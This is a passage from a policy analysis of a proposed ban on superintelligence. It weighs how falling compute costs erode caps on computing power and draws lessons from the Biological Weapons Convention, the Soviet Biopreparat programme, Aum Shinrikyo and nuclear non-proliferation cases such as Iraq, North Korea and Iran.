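As algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, more groups can reach it even if nobody buys another chip. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on a well-known test of general knowledge had 540 billion parameters, according to Scientific American. In 2024 a model with 3.8 billion did it. (The saving in compute was smaller than that, because developers train small models on a great deal of data.)

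If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* every year, the time it takes to fall by a factor *F* is

ln *F* ÷ ln *r*

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, and to a fall from 100,000 H100s to 16 for a five-month run on Astra's scale.

| Yearly reduction | 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | 100,000 H100s to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 12.6 years |
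| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| Sixteenfold | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |

At the threefold annual rate, a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall within about four years to 10²² FLOP, which two H100s can perform in five months, to keep forbidding the same capability. Epoch AI observes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it may suit a rule that only requires safety tests, but it would defeat a ban.

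The dollar cost falls faster than the amount of computing power needed, because chips also improve. According to Barnett, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this makes a given capability almost four times cheaper every year, and a hundred times cheaper in 3.4 years.

The threefold rate is the usual estimate, but it is far from certain. It rests mainly on a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for that result, or between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year. A separate method, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, gives 3.2-fold a year, with similar uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a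 range of two- to sixfold.

Some estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. It calls this method quite unreliable because there are few such models to compare. A sixteenfold rate is possible on this evidence, but a plan that depended on it, in either direction, would have very little support.

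Small projects may gain less than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the past decade's main innovations in training runs of different sizes. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the paper finds that it might be only twentyfold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than hardware improved over the same period. Most of the progress in large runs came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

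If this pattern holds, a hidden project with a few chips cannot count on a threefold improvement every year. But small gains at 10¹⁶ FLOP do not establish that gains are also small at the 10²² FLOP in the table, which is a million times more compute. The finding also concerns pretraining, while much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

All of these calculations concern the cost of matching a capability that somebody has already achieved. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, a cap of 10²⁴ would keep it out of reach for about eight years at the threefold rate and five at the sixfold rate. If it needed an idea that no one has had yet, these calculations couldn't predict when someone would have it.

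### Whether a ban would slow the fall

These rates come from years when companies spent heavily and researchers worked openly. Scher informally estimates that a ban making the research itself a crime would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey laws backed by prison, and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban would be enforced.

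If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then at 10 per cent of the earlier effort efficiency would grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of tripling, and the hundredfold fall would take 42 years instead of 4.2. That probably overstates the slowdown. Companies duplicate one another's work, so losing 90 per cent of researchers might reduce discoveries by less than 90 per cent. If progress only halved, the hundredfold fall would take about eight years. A government with a secret programme could also keep all its own researchers working while those in other countries stopped.

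Limits on chips would probably do more to slow algorithmic progress as time went on. In Barnett's data, the total compute used to develop a new innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none, and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take around 1,000 H100s to develop. The draft treaty would let nobody keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Barnett still concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would also need legal restrictions on research.

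### When AI systems do the research

Scher's estimate assumes that people do most of the work, but that is changing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) about every month, measured by what that use would cost at public prices.

An AI system that could do frontier research on its own would remove one of the main limits on small groups and minor states, their shortage of experts, because they could run many copies of it. The threat of prison may deter the people who run such a system, but it would not deter the system itself. Scher notes that these systems would be much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. He adds that inspectors could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they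 were monitoring people.

How much these systems would speed up research depends on whether chips or people limit it more, and researchers disagree about that. If most ideas need large experiments, a group with a thousand automated researchers and eight H100s would spend most of its time waiting for results. If careful reasoning and small experiments are enough, there could be far more capable groups than there are today. Scher's measures for a ban therefore include stopping the development and spread of AI that can do research.

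## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

Governments can hide much larger projects than a few researchers with eight chips. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a biological weapons programme for about twenty years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. It is the strongest historical case for the selection argument.

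### The American renunciation and the treaty

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or the poisons that organisms produce. On 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing them, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The country was giving up weapons it did not much want. One reason for the decision was that they lacked military usefulness, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Neither Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents.

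Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union left out both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring the weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It now has 187 member states, according to *About the Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

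A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, but by the late 1960s it was achieving so little that the military considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists. Zilinskas says this was probably because most senior officers had come to think nuclear weapons far superior, and because Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics.

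The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov revived the programme. He wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and he is said to have remarked that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, became his ally. Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the programme massively to the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971.

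Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but reported to the Ministry of Defence. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union already had a large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The whole programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime production, and Leitenberg writes that together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

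The programme achieved little for the effort put into it. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, and its scientists had used genetic engineering to try to make some pathogens deadlier and harder to treat. But none of the strains in the stockpile had been genetically modified. The bombs and aircraft sprayers could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

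### Why the Soviets thought the Americans were cheating

The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas explains that the Soviets suspected the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies.

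American intelligence had encouraged this belief. After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that a secret American programme continued. The White House learned of this in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the deception did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested the deception may have led the Soviets to produce more anthrax. Leitenberg later wrote, based on interviews with former officials and scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true, since a state that has already decided to cheat can still be misled about how much to produce.

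Inspections of American laboratories would probably not have removed the Soviet reason to cheat, as they would have in an assurance game. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, while Smirnov had strong reasons to say that it had not. He also thinks the General Staff valued weapons that its enemies didn't know about and could not defend against. A government with that motive would have cheated even if it trusted the Americans completely, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the key records remain classified, so his account of Soviet motives relies heavily on inference.

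### How the programme came to light

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In a 1994 study in Science, they mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died farther out along the same line.

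Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave more detail.

Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992 under American pressure and promised to close it. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American officials into its military laboratories, but talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed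 in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again claimed that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he could not say whether the weapons work had ever stopped.

The Soviet Union had a strong incentive to cheat in terms of the inequality *g* > *p* × *c*. The gain, *g*, included the chance to surprise enemies who had disarmed. The chance of detection, *p*, was low for 17 years because there were no inspections. The penalty for being caught, *c*, also turned out to be low, because Western leaders complained in private while they negotiated with Gorbachev about German reunification and nuclear arms.

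### The failure of the verification protocol

After these revelations the treaty's members tried to add the missing inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectorate like the one that checks civilian nuclear material.

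The American objection was partly right. A factory that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and Biopreparat exploited this overlap. But the Soviets would have struggled to explain to visitors why several huge plants equipped to make weapons stood idle. Inspections could have made a programme of that size much harder to hide, even if they missed a small one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

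A ban also has to deal with private groups that want to kill on a large scale. The best-documented example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, decided to hasten the end of the world. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons. The Mackenzie Institute's *Terrorism Profiles* reports that Japanese police concluded its assets had exceeded $1 billion at their peak. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

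The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, using bacteria from soil. It produced perhaps 450 tonnes of yellow liquid in crude homemade tanks. The liquid did not harm the mice that members tested it on, and a man who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. In 1990 members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, and the authorities did not notice.

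In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, but it had only a strain used in vaccines. In 1993 members sprayed 10 to 20 tonnes of liquid, first from the roof of a building in a residential area and later from a truck. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's most famous attack in 1995. No person is known to have fallen ill.

The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank.

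Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) explain the difference in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel". Endo, who had worked with viruses, lacked that feel. People learn such tacit knowledge by practising, usually beside somebody who already has it, so it is hard to get from books.

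The cult faced other obstacles besides its lack of skill. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were generally lax, but their occasional interest in the cult made it shut down its weapons work several times. Controls on dangerous organisms probably hindered the cult too. Bleek reports that it avoided ordering bacteria from established collections because it feared the police would trace the purchase, which left it with soil samples and a vaccine strain.

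The cult's failure is only modest evidence that terrorists cannot make biological weapons. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks later groups may be more competent. Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which one harmless attempt is little evidence that the next will be harmless. According to Fox News' *Study*, he also warned that synthetic biology was making such weapons easier for small groups to produce.

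### What the treaty caused

The selection argument predicts much of what happened. The United States and Britain obeyed the ban, while the Soviet Union broke it and ran the most dangerous programme. South Africa and Iraq also ran secret programmes in the 1980s, although South Africa had joined the treaty and Iraq had signed it.

But the treaty didn't create the Soviet programme, and probably did little to enlarge it. When the treaty opened for signature in 1972, the programme was more than forty years old and the decision to expand it had already been made. Soviet leaders feared a war with the United States or China, and Soviet biologists wanted money. Both motives would have existed without the treaty. The treaty may still have made cheating more attractive, because it allowed other states to neglect their defences. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared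 for a Soviet biological attack.

A continued American programme is also unlikely to have made the world safer. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. Several Soviet weapons scientists told him and Zilinskas that the writings of an American, Theodor Rosebury, were the main reason their government had strengthened its programme in the 1950s. If the American programme had continued, the Soviets would have had more to copy and a better excuse for copying it. American nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet biological attack, as an American biological arsenal might have done.

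The treaty's benefits are just as hard to establish. The American and British programmes had stopped before it existed. It probably made restarting them harder, and it may have persuaded other countries not to start, though most of the 187 members would never have built such weapons. No biological war followed, but nuclear deterrence and the difficulty of controlling an epidemic explain this at least as well as the treaty does. On balance the treaty probably lowered the danger somewhat, although it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

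### What carries over to AI

Biological weapons were easier to give up than advanced AI would be. Nixon abandoned a weapon that his government considered of little use, and the treaty still allowed the valuable parts of biology. Leading AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models that they improve with the same methods that might produce superintelligence. States would therefore give up much more by obeying an AI ban, and more of them would be tempted to cheat.

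The treaty permits or forbids work mainly according to its purpose, which made Biopreparat's civilian disguise so effective. A developer could likewise describe a forbidden training run as medical research. A compute cap avoids part of this problem because it applies whatever the developer intends, so an inspector with access to the chips would not have to guess at motives.

Defectors eventually exposed the Soviet programme, and it would also be hard to keep everyone loyal on an AI project with hundreds of engineers. But the first defector arrived 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, whereas a frontier training run takes about five months. A ban on AI could use whistleblowers to supplement inspections, but if it relied on them alone, a prohibited training run could finish before anyone reported it.

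The world also survived the Soviet violation because the Soviet Union never used its weapons in a war. In the worked example, *q* was the violator's chance of success. For Soviet biological weapons it was close to 1, yet the worst known consequence was an accident that killed dozens of people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would be disastrous as soon as anyone built it, even if its owner never meant to use it as a weapon. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to keep *q* low, which the Biological Weapons Convention did not do.

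Aum's experience is relevant mainly to small groups that try to train a frontier model themselves. They would need practical skill as well as chips, and they might not be able to acquire it with money alone. Downloading a finished model takes no comparable skill, so the cult's failure gives little reassurance about what such a group could do with a powerful model published by someone else.

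## Nuclear weapons: a ban that held for most states

Supporters of an AI ban cite the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons more often than any other precedent. Most of the world has kept to it for more than fifty years. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors, who keep track of a physical ingredient, as inspectors would track chips under an AI ban that relied on controlling them.

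### What the treaty forbids and allows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them, and every other member promises not to make or acquire them.

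In return, the members without nuclear weapons keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology agree to share it. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Each member without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Under these checks, called safeguards, the government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, put seals and cameras on the stores, and compare their results with the government's records.

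The audit is possible because every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which uranium bombs need, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment removes the uranium-238, usually in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Ignoring losses, removing about 860 of the 1,000 atoms leaves reactor fuel, which is 5 per cent uranium-235. Removing 988 leaves uranium at 60 per cent, and removing 992 leaves it at 90 per cent, the usual grade for weapons. Reactors produce plutonium, and a separate plant has to extract it from the used fuel.

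The treaty's main weakness is that it lets countries enrich uranium for reactors, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can check the material. Enriching uranium for reactors takes most of the effort needed to enrich it for bombs.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute).

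The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, five years before the NPT, and describing what might happen if the talks failed, so he had good reason to choose an alarming number. Many countries never wanted the bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both began work on weapons and stopped mainly under pressure from the United States, which protected them.

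Dozens of industrial countries could have built a bomb by now, so cost and difficulty don't explain why so few have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably mattered most to countries that would have built one only if their neighbours did, because inspections let each government see that the others were holding back.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and later tried to build a bomb in secret. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites it did not declare. Some historians argue that the raid made Saddam Hussein's government more determined to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings and found nothing wrong, because their job was to check the material Iraq had declared.

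The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere. They found that Iraq had been using huge electromagnets to enrich uranium, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and most Western experts considered obsolete. Estimates vary, but many put Iraq within a few years of a weapon.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. It requires countries that sign to declare much more, including where they make centrifuge parts. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for specks of enriched uranium. The IAEA considers these powers essential. In its 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the agency writes that it cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear work there until Iran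 applies the protocol again.

### The Khan network and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for reactor fuel. He took the designs to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so building a bomb did not violate the treaty.

From the late 1980s Khan also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. Libya received a bomb design as well. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, but Pakistan pardoned him and never tried him.

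Khan's network shows how a country outside a ban can weaken it for everyone else. The network's customers still had to build and run their own plants, and Libya never got its centrifuges working on any scale. By contrast, someone who sold a frontier model's parameters would be supplying a finished product.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When inspectors first tested samples from the country in 1992, they found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but the deal collapsed in 2002 when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and exploded its first bomb in October 2006. It had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017.

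Detection worked better in North Korea than in Iraq. In the inequality *g* > *p* × *c*, the chance of being caught, *p*, was high, but the penalty, *c*, was too low. The government was already isolated, so sanctions hurt it much less than they would hurt most others. An attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

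### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s while it was outside the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. He publicly disclosed the bombs and their dismantling in 1993. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

South Africa had lost its main reasons to keep its nuclear weapons, because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk's white minority government also wanted to end the country's international isolation, and it may not have wanted a black majority government to inherit the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a recognised way to end that isolation, but it probably wasn't what made South Africa disarm.

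The IAEA could verify South Africa's disarmament by comparing its production records with the enriched uranium that remained. Inspectors could not do the same for an AI model, because a government could delete a dangerous model in front of them and keep a copy on a hidden drive.

### Iran, inspected and then bombed

Iran has been a member of the treaty since it took effect, but Western officials suspect it had a secret weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran denies ever wanting a bomb. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, and Iran then went well past the limits. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

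Inspectors still knew a great deal. They were in Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and its inspectors had directly verified all but eight kilograms. The full stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a possible bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

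On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not co-operated with an investigation into undeclared material. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended co-operation with the inspectors. In September it agreed on a way for them to return, but it cancelled the deal in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that had not formally ended by late November.

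The strikes damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, and IAEA director Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair them. But the inspectors have lost track of the uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, and nobody outside Iran can confirm whether that uranium is still there.

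Iran has not left the treaty, though in September members of parliament proposed leaving, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). That month the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. The referral is likely to have little effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed it and can veto any penalty. In November, deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would not see the bombed sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. Two weeks later the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the IAEA must also condemn the strikes first, according to JNS's *Iran*.

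Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. Whether or not that is fair, a government that expects inspections to help an attacker choose targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Inspections of data centres could meet the same resistance if governments threatened to attack countries that broke or refused an AI ban.

### Did the treaty leave the bomb to the worst states?

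Every country that has built its first nuclear weapon since the treaty opened was outside the treaty when it tested or assembled one. This is partly true by definition, because a country that keeps its promise under the treaty cannot build the bomb. So although the pattern resembles the selection effect, it would be the same whether the treaty had stopped a hundred countries or none.

North Korea fits the selection argument best. It is a dictatorship that ignored its obligations and has the bomb, while South Korea, a democracy that met its obligations, does not. India and Pakistan fit less well. India was mainly worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and Pakistan was worried about India. Israel's programme was older than the NPT. All three would probably have built their weapons even if there had been no treaty.

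A rough calculation can estimate the treaty's effect on the total danger. Suppose that without it there would now be 20 nuclear powers, which is within Kennedy's range, instead of nine, and that each of the 11 extra ones would have had a small yearly chance *r* of starting a nuclear war. The treaty has then avoided a yearly risk of about 11*r*. To cancel that out, it would have to have raised the risk from each of the four nuclear powers outside it by 2.75*r*, almost three times the whole risk from an ordinary nuclear power. There is no good evidence of such a large effect.

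The number of possible nuclear conflicts also grows faster than the number of nuclear-armed countries. Nine countries form 36 pairs and 20 form 190, although most of those pairs have no quarrel.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make wars less likely, because leaders behave cautiously when the other side can destroy their cities. If he was right, the treaty's success did less good than it seems. But his argument depends on every new nuclear power keeping control of its weapons, even during a coup or a false alarm, and more nuclear powers mean more chances for one to lose control. On balance, the treaty has probably made nuclear war less likely, even though it did not stop North Korea.

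It has done much less about the weapons that already existed. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967, but the Soviet one kept growing until about 1986. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026, far fewer than in the 1980s. They also estimate that the number available for use had risen by about 130 in a year. Researchers quoted by the German broadcaster DW say more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence.

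### Uranium compared with AI chips

The table compares the materials that inspectors would have to control.

| | Bomb-grade uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | Few, mostly in research reactors and naval reactors | Many, across the economy |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb, by the IAEA's measure | About 100,000 H100s for a model like Astra, and fewer each year for the same capability |
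| Where the supply starts | Uranium mines in many countries | Almost entirely one manufacturer, TSMC |
| Traces left behind | Particles that inspectors can find years later | No comparable physical trace of a training run |
| Result | A bomb that can be used once | A model that anyone with the files can copy |

A project that needs only a few chips is easier to hide than an enrichment plant. Eight chips fit in one machine, which would look to an inspector like ordinary computer equipment. But a frontier training project on Astra's scale may be harder to hide than a small enrichment plant, at least until algorithmic progress reduces the computing power it needs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 110 megawatts, while a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year uses far less electricity and can fit in an ordinary industrial building.

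Nuclear inspectors had the advantage of starting early. Few countries had nuclear industries in 1970, and most new plants came under safeguards as they opened. An AI inspectorate would start with about 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, and tracking them would be a large task in itself.

Commercial demand also makes AI harder to ban. Nuclear fuel goes mainly to power companies that governments already license, whereas companies in almost every industry want AI. The NPT addressed demand for nuclear energy by offering help with reactors to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence could similarly offer medical AI and other approved systems to countries that join. But permitted AI work could also help a government prepare to build superintelligence, as enriching reactor fuel can help it prepare to build nuclear weapons.

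The NPT also preserved the strongest countries' advantage by letting them keep their weapons, which gave them good reason to enforce it. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be fairer, because nobody would be allowed to have it. But the United States and China, whose support it would need most, would also have the most to give up. A closer copy of the NPT would let those two keep working toward superintelligence and stop everyone else, which would not make anyone safe if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger.

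### How supporters of a ban reply

Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. They also believe that the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear power industry through regulation, which they regret but cite as proof that governments can hold back a valuable technology when they want to. However, other countries kept building reactors, and a ban on superintelligence would have to work everywhere, so the American example doesn't show that such a ban could succeed.

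Yudkowsky and Soares accept that controls would have to cover the hardware. They want AI chips and large data centres to be designed, like nuclear reactors, so that operators can shut them down quickly in an emergency. They say that a shutdown switch would be cheap but would not be enough on its own, since people might not notice the danger in time to use it. They also think that better verification methods would let governments permit more kinds of AI, which would reduce the commercial cost of a ban.

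The difference between nuclear weapons and AI that is hardest to answer is that everybody knew what a nuclear weapon could do. By 1968 the world had seen Hiroshima, hundreds of tests and the Cuban missile crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people associate nuclear power with destroyed cities and AI with helpful chatbots, but they reply that governments would act if they understood the threat. They may be right, but the governments that negotiated the NPT had already seen a nuclear attack that humanity survived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to leave no survivors, so governments would have to agree to their ban before seeing such a disaster.

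## Genetic research: a moratorium that held and one that was broken

In 1974 a group of biologists persuaded their colleagues to stop some genetic experiments before the work had hurt anyone. In 2015 biologists tried to prevent the birth of babies from gene-edited embryos, but in 2018 one scientist produced such babies. Small laboratories could do both kinds of work, so inspectors would have had no large facility to monitor, such as an enrichment plant or a data centre.

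### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, then discussed it with friends and gave up the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

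By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that other researchers wrote to ask for plasmids, and that some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. Berg said he was "really shocked".

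In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in Science. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already exist;
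2. joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They wanted the halt to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules spreading, and they called for an international conference early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

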